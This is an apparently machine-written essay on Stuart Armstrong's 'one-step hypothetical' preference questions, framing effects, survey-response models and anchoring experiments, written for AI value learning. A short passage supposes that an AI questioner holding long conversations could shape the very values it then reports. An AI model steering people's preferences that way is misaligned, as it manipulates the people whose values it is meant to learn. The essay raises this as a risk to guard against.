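# Contradictory answers to hypothetical preference questions, and what they reveal about a person's values

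## Armstrong's claim about hypothetical preference questions

A hypothetical preference question asks a person to judge a situation they are not in. Pollsters, economists and moral philosophers ask such questions, as do researchers who want an AI system to work out what a person values. A person's answer can change with the wording of the question or the day it is asked. Suppose a friend tells a woman over dinner that explorers have found a living tribe of Neanderthals, and asks whether its members should have human rights. She has never thought about it, but she pictures parents and children around a fire and says yes. Some weeks later, when she has learned nothing more about Neanderthals, a survey asks her whether the law should extend human rights to another species, such as this tribe. She thinks of courts and zoos, and says no.

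The question about the tribe comes from *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He wrote it for an online forum on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. He published it between July 2018, when he posted the worked example it builds on, and 28 January 2019, when he followed it with *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*. He expected answers to questions like this one to conflict with each other more than answers to familiar questions do, and he expected the pattern of conflict to be informative about the person.

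A preference ranks one situation as better than another. A utility function gives every possible situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. No utility function can put "the tribe has rights" both above and below "the tribe has no rights", so an AI constructing one for the woman at dinner can't accept both of her answers as they stand. Reward inference means estimating what someone values from their choices or answers. It always requires a model of how values produce behaviour. A man who loses at chess every evening may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and his moves fit either explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong said a paper he co-wrote had shown rigorously that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences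 and its rationality from behaviour alone without assuming something about one of them.

To get round this, Armstrong stopped looking only at behaviour and located preferences in people's mental models, the small pictures of part of the world inside which they think "that would be better". His example in the interview is someone planning a trip to the cinema who would rather bring along a friend they like. Their model contains only the film, themselves, and whether the friend is there. Armstrong calls this kind of judgement a partial preference. It holds that one situation is better than another within the model, other things being equal, but it doesn't give a rule for what the person would want in every circumstance. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, by another writer on the forum, describes a partial preference more simply as a statement that A is better than B,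 with a context attached.

People hold very few of these judgements in mind at once. While writing his post, Armstrong was thinking about how to explain himself, not about his politics or taste in music, though he could have described them immediately if asked. He borrows a comparison with translators from Wei Dai, another writer on these questions. A translator knows far more than they could list by introspection, and giving them a sentence to translate brings that knowledge out. The reason to ask hypothetical questions is that an observer who only watched would wait a very long time to see most of what a person cares about.

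### From a question to a judgement

In the formal version, *W* is the set of all possible worlds. People think with a model *M* rather than about whole worlds. The model contains variables, which Armstrong calls properties, and each property has its own list of possible values. A basic set of states, *S*, restricts some properties and lets the rest take any value. A general set of states is a union of basic ones. A function *g* maps each set of states to the worlds that fit its description.

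Armstrong illustrates this with gossip about four friends. The model has six yes-or-no properties, one for each pair who might be sleeping together. Twelve more properties cover what each friend believes about the pairs that do not include them, and these can be "yes", "no" or "don't know". That already allows about 34 million complete descriptions. A piece of gossip specifies only four of the eighteen properties: X is sleeping with Y, Y is not sleeping with Z, A does not realise that X is sleeping with Y, and A wrongly believes that Y is sleeping with Z.

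The judgement, *J*, takes two sets of states and returns a number. The sign shows which set the person thinks is better, and the size gives the strength, or weight, of the preference. Armstrong concedes that weight is difficult to define. Let *S* be the gossip above and *S*′ the same gossip, except that A correctly believes Y and Z are not sleeping together. Someone who cares about honesty might judge *J*(*S*, *S*′) = −1, because it is worse for A to believe a lie.

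*J* is partial, meaning that it has a value for at least one pair and may have none for the others. It is also antisymmetric, so *J*(*S*, *S*′) = −*J*(*S*′, *S*). If *S* is worse than *S*′ by 1, then *S*′ is better than *S* by 1. A person therefore cannot rank the same two situations both ways within one judgement, though they can still rank situations in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). A direct reversal like the woman's must involve two separate judgements.

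A reader who commented on *One-step hypothetical preferences* objected that they might rank eating an apple above eating an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong saw this as a preference that depends on a condition, in this case the day. The reader accepted this account but worried that if a condition is so easy to overlook in a choice between two pieces of fruit, the formalism might leave out other things too. They also doubted that anything in the mind is a preference, rather than a pattern of action that we later describe as one. The first worry matters for Armstrong's claim because an overlooked condition can make two compatible answers look contradictory.

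The last part of the construction links questions to judgements. Armstrong uses "hypothetical" to mean any short intervention that gets a person to think with some model and judge within it. This could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The set *H*ₜ contains all the interventions that could happen at time *t*, and a map, *f*, takes each one to the pair (*M*, *J*) that it would cause.

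A question prompts both a mental model of the issue and a judgement within that model, so two phrasings can produce different results in two ways. They can evoke different models of the same issue, as with the family round the fire and the statute about species, or they can evoke the same model but change the judgement within it. Armstrong allows for both, and he adds that the same words can produce different reactions at different times or when different people ask.

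*f* has a value as long as the person thinks of an answer, even if they don't say it. This follows from Armstrong's view that preferences are in a person's internal model. He told the Future of Life Institute that people lie in politics, in court and in ordinary social life, and that when they knowingly do so, their words don't match that model. This makes his claim harder to test, because experiments record what people say or tick, which is evidence about *f* only to the extent that it matches what they think.

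### Why the question must be short and come first

Armstrong requires each intervention to be short and to be the first in its period, *T*. He suggests a week for *T*, because not every moment suits reflection. Both restrictions are meant to keep the answer as close as possible to the person's initial reaction. A long conversation can change what a person values, so an AI allowed to hold long conversations could produce the values it then reports.

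Because the intervention must come first, an observer can collect only one of the conflicting answers that Armstrong predicts. The map *f* records what the woman would think if the friend's question came first that week, and also what she would think if the survey came first. Once she has heard the friend, the survey is no longer a first intervention, and she responds to it having already taken a view on Neanderthals. Researchers can work around this by putting different wordings to different people and comparing the groups, but that gives no pair of answers from any one person. They can also wait long enough and ask the same person again, though that person may remember what they said or have changed.

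Armstrong calls *f* highly idealised, since nobody could try the vast number of possible interventions on a real human. He leaves the AI to estimate *f* and, through it, the person's preferences. In the follow-up post, he says that in practice a person could be asked one question, or maybe two, before their attitude shifts and taints further data. An AI would have to fill in the rest from what it knows of the person's other judgements, or from a model of their brain good enough to simulate the missing answers.

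A commenter on the follow-up post thought that Armstrong might have it backwards, and that perhaps the original answer is the tainted one, because people usually regard their opinions as more valid after longer thought. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article on how to learn human values by asking people questions, similarly suggests that asking people directly which of two things they prefer may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Armstrong's restriction to first reactions makes most sense as a defence against the questioner. The case for it is strong if the questioner is a capable AI with a stake in the result, because that AI would also be choosing the arguments, but much weaker if the questioner is harmless and the arguments are fair.

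### One step from the present

Armstrong uses the term "zero-step hypothetical" for an ordinary question that a person can answer from views they already have, such as what music they like. A one-step hypothetical raises an issue that is new to the person but does not otherwise change them. Besides the Neanderthals, he suggests unfamiliar thought experiments from moral philosophy and ideas that cut across the person's usual political boundaries.

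Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Armstrong presents his question as the smallest possible step in that direction, in which the person faces one new problem but does not become wiser.

Going further than one step brings back the danger that the restrictions were meant to remove. In *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019), Armstrong objects that an AI relying on the preferences a person would have many steps from the present could influence those preferences along the way. He adds that projecting today's preferences into the distant situation does not solve the problem, because they may be wrong there, and the person may end up railing against the wishes of their past self.

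One-step hypotheticals have a smaller version of that problem too. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019), Armstrong describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but who believes today that they will want apples tomorrow. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, they would wrongly say apples. He considers this a known problem with such hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

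### Two expectations

Armstrong added the claim to the original post after a reader, avturchin, asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force a person to make a choice. Avturchin suggested that someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons why the answer should be true. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both. He thought the answers would sometimes contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, and would do so more than answers to ordinary questions. But he expected that they would not be completely random, and that the pattern of contradiction would be relevant. He set the later rationalising aside because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. This addresses the problem for the idealised map, but not for a real person who has to answer twice.

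The post does not explain why new questions should produce more conflict. Armstrong came closer to an explanation in the 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, using the example of a country that elects someone dubious, who then starts to do authoritarian things. A citizen may have one mental category for tyranny, which people should resist, and another for the normal democratic process, which they should put up with until the next vote. The case has features of both. Armstrong even said that people have no preference about a situation they have never considered, which seems to contradict the idea that a question reveals a hidden preference. Both can be true if people already have an attitude toward each category and the question makes them choose which category applies. The wording then determines which attitude they express, so their answers conflict even though each shows something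 true about them.

If that is the mechanism, conflict should appear when a new case partly fits two categories, and newness alone should not be enough to cause it. Most people have never considered whether a newly discovered village of ordinary human beings should have human rights, but hardly anyone would waver, because the case clearly fits one category. This prediction is narrower than Armstrong's claim, and unfamiliar questions may produce more conflict on average only because more of them involve cases that partly fit two categories.

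Armstrong offered both halves of the claim as expectations and cited no data for either. The first half compares rates, so researchers can check it by counting if they agree on what counts as a contradiction. The second half combines two properties, non-randomness and relevance, and a pattern of answers can have the first without the second. A pattern is non-random if something about the question or the occasion predicts it, as in the follow-up post, where an imaginary person prices a small violin differently at different times of day. It is relevant only if it also bears on what the person values. For example, if someone always agrees with the option listed first, an observer can predict their answers but can't learn from them what the person values concerning Neanderthals.

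## When two different answers contradict each other

Two answers contradict each other when the same person gives both, they cannot both be true, and the person has the same options, information and considered view each time. A contradiction can have any cause, including the wording of a question or a mistake in writing down the answer. But many pairs of answers that look contradictory do not meet this definition. Anyone who tests Armstrong's expectation by counting contradictions has to exclude those pairs, or the count will include people who answered two different questions.

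### The same person and the same options

The best-known conflicting answers in psychology come from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, even though both groups had the same two options. Programs A and C each leave 200 people alive and 400 dead, and B and D offer the same odds.

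Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by supposing that people see outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. In the other version, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain.

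No student answered both versions, so the experiment recorded no contradictions. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people (72 minus 22) would have chosen the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Armstrong's map of hypothetical answers records something close to this.

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which the same people answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Participants chose the certain programme 71% of the time when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% of participants showed the effect in their own pair of answers. These figures include only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and answering one version first may have led people to give a matching answer to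 the other.

To contradict each other, two answers must also be about the same options. Under *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong treated a reader's switch between apples and oranges as a preference conditional on the day. Once the descriptions include the day, the person has compared an apple today with an orange today, and an apple tomorrow with an orange tomorrow. One utility function can rank all four options.

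The woman who gave two answers about the Neanderthals has a similar defence, because only the survey's question covered more than the tribe. She might want rights for the tribe and still oppose a law broad enough to cover chimpanzees. Her answers contradict each other only if both questions were about the same law and the same tribe, so we will assume from here on that they were.

This defence is too broad, because it can explain away any contradiction. The reader in the fruit exchange was willing to let preferences depend on conditions "up to and including the entire history of the observable universe". That history has grown by the time anyone hears a second question, so nobody ever faces the same options twice and no two answers can conflict. The reader concluded that conditional preferences were neutral evidence about whether Armstrong's theory explains anything. That seems right, because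 a theory that fits every possible pair of answers gains no support from any of them.

Something has to limit which conditions count. Kahneman later wrote, in a passage McKenzie and colleagues quote, that he and Tversky had come to leave this to the person making the decision. If someone considers both problems and thinks the difference between them is important enough to justify different choices, the choices are coherent. Most people would think that having eaten an apple yesterday justifies a different choice. By the same test, quite a few conflicting answers to the disease problem are not contradictions. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch, only 69% of the people who had switched in one and 47% in the other said afterwards that the two versions should get the same response.

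People can invent reasons after the fact, though, so a condition should also predict answers it wasn't brought in to explain. If the fruit eater wants variety, they should turn down a second pear as well. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a habit of picking the first option on a list can also predict answers. A condition that meets both tests is a reasonable candidate for part of what the person values.

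### What the wording tells the listener

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, argue that such descriptions can still give a listener different information. An experimenter has to state a fact in particular words, so the participant learns both the fact and that the experimenter chose those words over others.

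Their argument uses probability. Let *C* be a background fact that matters to the choice, such as a new treatment working better than the usual one. If speakers are more likely to say "80% survive" when *C* is true than when it is false, then *C* is more probable after "80% survive" than after "20% die". Suppose half of new treatments are better than usual, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better ones but only 40% of the rest, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who hears the survival rate should put the chance of a better treatment at two in three, while one who hears the death rate should put it at one in four. The two patients can therefore make different decisions without either reasoning badly.

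Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences produce the effect. They gave 414 students the job of recruiting a basketball player with a "quite unusual" record. Some read that he had made 40% of his shots and rated his value at 4.93 on a scale from 0 to 10, while others read that he had missed 60% and rated it at 3.42. A further group read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player shoots instead of rating him. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. The experimenters then passed each estimate to a new student, who read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%. Although these new students all read the same description, they rated him at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came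 from someone who had read "missed".

So the inference alone can produce a gap. This gap was about half the size of the original in standardised terms. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out that wording also affects answers in other ways. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues found a smaller effect among people who knew basketball well, as one would expect if they had less need to infer what is typical from the wording.

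It is less clear that this explains the disease problem. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the programmes to a committee, 81% of those who favoured the certain programme described its result as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who favoured the gamble, so a listener could learn something about the speaker's preference. But the speakers mostly described the gamble by mentioning both lives and deaths, whereas the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms. Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary, and McKenzie and colleagues still considered the question unsettled in 2025.

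The argument may matter more for the questions Armstrong has in mind. Someone who has never thought about living Neanderthals has little to base an answer on except the question's wording. The phrase "another species" suggests that the survey's writer sees the tribe as less like us than the friend did, and the woman may reasonably treat that as evidence about what Neanderthals are like. If she does, her two answers rest on different beliefs and don't contradict each other.

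A different explanation of the disease problem is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the first programme could save everyone, while the second could save no more than 200, so preferring the first is sensible. Strictly, this fails the options condition, because people given the two wordings are choosing between different programmes.

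In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) reports an experiment in which he asked people which reading they had used. The problem was much like the original, but the 600 people at risk were in a war-torn region. After choosing, 64% said they had taken the number to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The wording made a difference only among the "at least" readers. Because people were asked after they chose, some may have settled on a reading that made their choice look sensible.

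Later tests suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" had shrunk the gap between the two wordings from 32 percentage points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong effect even with "exactly" included. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, removed the ambiguity by stating what happens to everyone at risk, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", and the effect remained in a sample of 1,697 American adults. DeKay concludes from the research as a whole that ambiguity may be enough to produce the effect but does not seem to be necessary for it. Some people who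 answer the two versions differently therefore probably understood the options.

### Changes of mind and missing preferences

A person who changes their mind gives up the first answer. Suppose the woman spends a month thinking about what human rights are for, learns no new facts, and decides that only members of our own species can have them. She would now say no to her friend too if he repeated the question in its original words. If she says yes to him again and no to the next survey, she hasn't changed her mind; her answer just depends on how the question is worded.

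Kahneman and Tversky believed that the disease problem produced this kind of contradiction. McKenzie and colleagues quote a 1984 passage in which the two describe people who reread both versions, still wanted the certain programme in one and the gamble in the other, and also wanted to be consistent. That would be a very clear contradiction, but Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people reacted that way.

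In other cases, the person has no ranking for the answers to contradict. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally can order tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. If they are exactly indifferent, even a slight improvement to one option, such as a free biscuit with the tea, should make them prefer it.

When a person can't compare two options, slightly improving one may still leave them unable to choose, whereas an indifferent person would then prefer the improved option. To adapt an example from McKenzie and colleagues, suppose someone choosing a flat scores each one for light and quiet, and thinks a point of light is worth between two and three points of quiet, with no more exact figure in mind. They would prefer a flat that scores 5 for light and 5 for quiet to one that scores 4 and 6, because it offers an extra point of light for only one point of quiet. But they can't rank the first flat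 against one that scores 4 and 7.5, because the extra point of light now comes with 2.5 fewer points of quiet. Raising the first flat's quiet to 5.1 narrows that gap to 2.4, which is between two and three, so they still can't rank the two flats.

A conflict between values can also leave options unranked. McKenzie and colleagues cite Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. If neither duty outweighs the other, he can choose either without making a mistake.

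A person can therefore make opposite choices between the same options, with the same information and the same view, without contradicting themselves. This isn't true of statements about which option is better. If the flat hunter says on Monday that the first flat is better and on Tuesday that the second is, at least one statement is false, and both are false if neither flat is better by the person's own standards. Many experiments record only a forced choice, so their results don't show whether people thought the option they chose was better or simply had to pick one. This matters especially in the disease problem, where both programmes save 200 people on average. Anyone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them and may pick A in one version and D in the other.

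DeKay also asked participants to mark how strongly they preferred one option, on a scale whose midpoint was labeled "no preference at all". Choosing the midpoint shows that a person has no preference between the options. To tell whether they are indifferent or can't compare the options, a researcher has to improve one option slightly and see whether the person then prefers it.

### One outcome under two descriptions

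The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that someone can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions. Sartre's student is a possible example. He may prefer to stay at home when he thinks of staying as looking after his mother, and prefer to go when he thinks of staying as leaving the fighting to others, while knowing that both describe the same act. As McKenzie and colleagues explain Bermúdez's view, a person with conflicting values reasons well by taking up each point of view in turn and working out where they agree and differ. Until the conflict is resolved, different descriptions will bring out different preferences. Bermúdez thinks this can result from the flexibility that rationality requires.

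A defender of consistency can reply that the student's two preferences might be about different aspects of staying at home, which is good in that it helps his mother and bad in that it leaves others to fight. Those judgements are compatible, but they don't rank one outcome in two ways. Alternatively, each preference might be a verdict on what to do, all things considered. The descriptions make no difference to what happens, so once he knows that they refer to the same act, he can't hold both verdicts. If he has no verdict yet, his options are unranked, as in the flat hunter's case.

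I find this reply convincing against the claim that two overall rankings can both stand, but it leaves much of Bermúdez's point intact. Armstrong's partial preferences hold only when other things are equal, so they are judgements about aspects. The woman's "yes" and "no" can both be true partial preferences, and they contradict each other only if she meant each as her verdict on the law. McKenzie and colleagues add that anyone defending a particular wording effect this way has to show that it comes from a conflict of values. Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple cases like the disease problem.

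### Classifying a pair of answers

An observer with two conflicting answers can check the conditions in order. The early checks require little more than the record of what was asked, but the later ones require questioning the person again. That may change the person's view, so it makes sense to leave those checks until last.

1. Check that one person gave both answers. A gap between two groups shows that the wording had an effect, but doesn't identify anyone who contradicted themselves.
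2. Compare the options as the person understood them, including whether "200" meant "at least 200". If they differ, and the difference passes both tests for a condition, the preference is conditional.
3. Find out what the person knew each time and what they took the wording to imply. If a difference in belief explains the two answers, they are compatible.
4. Repeat the first question in its original words. A person who now gives the second answer to it, and can explain why, has changed their mind.
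5. Offer "no preference" as an answer. If the person takes it, improve one option slightly to separate indifference from an inability to compare. The earlier choices are compatible in both cases.
6. Ask whether each answer was a verdict or a judgement about one aspect of the case. Judgements about different aspects can both stand as partial preferences. Two opposite verdicts that have come through every earlier check are a contradiction.

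## Whether unfamiliar questions produce more conflict than familiar ones

Armstrong expected one-step hypotheticals to contradict each other more often than ordinary questions do. Research on how people answer surveys suggests an argument for this:

1. People answer a familiar question by recalling a view they already hold.
2. They answer an unfamiliar question by constructing a view from whatever comes to mind.
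3. What comes to mind depends on the wording of the question and the moment when someone asks it.
4. So answers to unfamiliar questions vary more with wording and timing, and conflict more often.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without the further premise that an unfamiliar question can prompt thoughts that favour different answers. If everything a person could think of favours the same answer, as with the newly discovered village of ordinary people, they will give that answer whichever thought comes to mind.

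It is doubtful that people simply recall their views on familiar subjects. Koriat and Adiv (2011) describe a puzzle in research on attitudes: most attitudes seem very stable in daily life, yet experimenters can change them quite easily. If people were simply recalling their views, it would be surprising that experimenters could change them so easily.

### Preferences formed while answering

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, bases the idea largely on experiments in which people ranked the same two options differently depending on how they had to respond. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a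 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average.

When people chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. According to Slovic, people setting a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money, and don't adjust it far enough for the odds. When choosing, they pay more attention to the odds.

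Slovic applies this account to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The options need not be unfamiliar, since choosing a home can be hard even for someone who has lived in several. In one study he describes, people faced a less familiar problem, comparing cleaner air with an upgraded computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. In another experiment, ordinary gambles for money produced reversals at the same rate, while gambles for prizes such as a restaurant dinner produced them at a rate of 24%. These studies were not designed to be compared with each other, but they give no sign that the less familiar problem caused more conflict.

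### A sample of considerations

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) states the second and third premises most clearly. It defines a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. In its model, most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A person who is asked a question thinks of a few of these, partly by chance, and answers with their average. Considerations the person has thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

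Suppose the woman who was asked about the Neanderthals has ten equally strong considerations, six for giving the tribe rights and four against. Each time someone asks, three come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two considerations in favour, so she says yes with a probability of two-thirds. The chance that she gives opposite answers on two separate occasions is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 44%, even though her ten considerations are the same both times.

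The chance of a reversal depends on how many considerations come to mind and how evenly they divide:

| Considerations that come to mind | Six for, four against | Eight for, two against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 32% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |
| 5 | 39% | 0% |
| 7 | 28% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Wording can increase the conflict. Suppose the friend's question always brings one favourable consideration to mind, the survey's question always brings one unfavourable consideration to mind, and the other two considerations in each case are still random. She then has a 5/6 chance of saying yes to the friend and a 5/12 chance of saying yes to the survey. The chance that the two answers differ rises to 56%.

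In this model, familiarity matters because someone who has rarely thought about a subject may have only one consideration in mind when they have to answer quickly. But the balance of considerations can matter more. With an eight-to-two split and one consideration in mind, people reverse their answers 32% of the time, while with a six-to-four split and five in mind, they reverse them 39% of the time. A familiar question on which someone is closely divided can therefore produce more conflict than a new one on which they lean strongly one way.

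Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a 1987 survey that asked Americans twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black people. Before answering, half of the participants described what came to mind, and about 75% of them showed some sign of mixed views. Depending on the issue, 54% to 63% of the people in this half whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split gave the same answer both times, compared with 73% to 88% of those whose remarks all favoured one side.

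The relationship was stronger among people who explained themselves after answering, but their explanations may partly have been justifications for answers they had already given. Someone who changed sides would defend one side in May and the other in June, and so would appear to have mixed views even if the reasons they gave had not influenced their answers.

One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in the first interview, because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman found that mixed remarks within a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. The conflict was mostly between interviews, so people like the teacher could feel sure of themselves both times. The teacher changed positions on a familiar subject, which counts against the idea that people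 answer such questions by simply recalling views they already hold.

If people change their answers because different considerations come to mind, a question that supplies the main considerations should get steadier answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared questions with and without such arguments and found only modest support for this prediction. In a later reassessment of his work, Zaller also accepted that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

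The model does predict that familiarity makes answers steadier. People who know more about politics should have more considerations available and so give steadier answers. Early studies didn't find this, but later ones that tested people's political knowledge did. Answers about everyday concerns should be steadier for the same reason, and Zaller and Feldman point to evidence on racial and moral issues. But people often have strong feelings about these issues, so the evidence can't show that familiarity alone is responsible.

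### Random answers and measurement error

Zaller and Feldman were responding to two older explanations of unstable answers. In 1964, Philip Converse argued that many people have no meaningful view on the issue they are asked about and politely pick an answer almost at random. Christopher Achen and others replied that the instability is measurement error, because people do have stable attitudes but have trouble fitting them to vaguely worded questions.

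In a 1980 national survey that interviewed people twice, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer to typical questions both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Most of those who changed their answers moved to or from the middle of the scale or "unsure", rather than from one side to the other. On relations with Russia, 13% switched between wanting more cooperation and wanting a tougher line. On government services, 10% switched between cutting them and keeping them.

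The two explanations make different predictions about repeated answers, but the difference is hard to detect. In a simple version of Achen's view, everyone has a stable leaning. Half of people lean towards yes and half towards no, and each person's answer matches their leaning 80% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

A second hypothetical population fits Converse's view. In it, 36% of people never change their answer, with equal numbers always saying yes and always saying no, and the other 64% answer at random each time, with equal chances of yes and no. Two answers agree 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), as in the first population, and three answers all agree 52% of the time in both. The populations differ slightly at the fourth interview, when all four answers agree for 41% of the first population and 44% of the second.

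Repeated answers can't distinguish Zaller and Feldman's model from Achen's in this example. Someone who answers from one consideration at a time, and has 80% of their considerations on one side, also gives that side's answer 80% of the time. Researchers need other evidence, such as what people were thinking when they answered or which features of a question make its answers less stable. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick studied 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed the same people three times. They found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable. That fits Achen's view, because it ties some of the instability to the question's format rather than its subject.

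Unfamiliar questions could produce more conflict under all three explanations, but for different reasons. If Converse is right, more people would have no opinion, so the extra reversals would reveal nothing about their values. If Achen is right, the increase would depend on whether people find it harder to fit their attitudes to the available answers. Zaller and Feldman's model is the only one that treats the extra reversals as a sign that the person has considerations on both sides, which is closest to what Armstrong expected.

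### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

A person's answers can also be consistent with each other and still depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each item for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. They knew they might have to buy one of the items.

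Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The arbitrary number, known as an anchor, changed how much students offered but barely affected how they ranked the items.

Another experiment used something without a market price, a loud, high-pitched sound. The 132 participants heard it for 30 seconds. The experimenters then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds lasting 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. People who had been asked about 50 cents wanted an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those asked about 10. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the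 gap between them did not close over the nine rounds.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be sure that a minute of the noise is worth more than 20 cents and less than a dollar, but have no view about the amounts in between. The first question pushes them to choose a price in that range. They know that a longer sound should cost more, so they set their other prices around the first one. Their prices are then consistent with one another, even though a different first question would have produced a different set.

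A further experiment supports this explanation. Participants heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, each with its own anchor. The anchors were 10, 50 and 90 cents for one group, and 90, 50 and 10 for the other. The first anchor had more influence than the most recent one. For the third sound, the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, even though its latest anchor was 10, while the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45.

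Researchers can undercount contradictions if they ask several questions about one unfamiliar subject in a single sitting, because each answer may follow from the first. To find the conflict, they have to vary which question comes first, as Armstrong's map of first reactions does. A new subject could therefore produce a lot of conflict in the map and very little in a conversation.

These differences are less clearly contradictions, because a person with only a range in mind has no exact price to misreport. The anchor also didn't change how annoying people found the sound when they ranked it against events like just missing a bus. But the effect also appeared in an experiment without money, in which people chose between hearing the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People first asked about one minute of the sound would accept up to 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the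 drink, while those first asked about three minutes would accept 162 seconds.

None of this shows that unfamiliar things are more vulnerable. Students with social security numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more for the ordinary products than the others. When social security numbers were the anchors for the unfamiliar sound, the gap was 62%. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it runs against the claim. A follow-up article, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, questioned whether people always know if even a familiar activity is pleasant.

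Later experiments have found weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects on what people would pay for common goods, and none for lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the sound and found a smaller effect. An arbitrary starting number can still shift a person's otherwise orderly prices, but probably by less than the first experiments suggested.

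### Firm convictions and wording effects

Across 27 experiments within national telephone surveys, Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, found that none of three measures of how firmly people held their views predicted whose answers depended on the version of the question. Many survey researchers had assumed that people with firm views would give the same answer however someone put the question. Each experiment gave half of the respondents one version and the other half another. The interviewer then asked how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

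Seven of the experiments changed the order of the questions or answers and also measured certainty. This table gives the difference between the two versions in percentage points:

| Subject and date | More certain people | Less certain people |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, August 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Abortion, January 1981 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| Abortion, October 1981 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Oil supplies, late 1982 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
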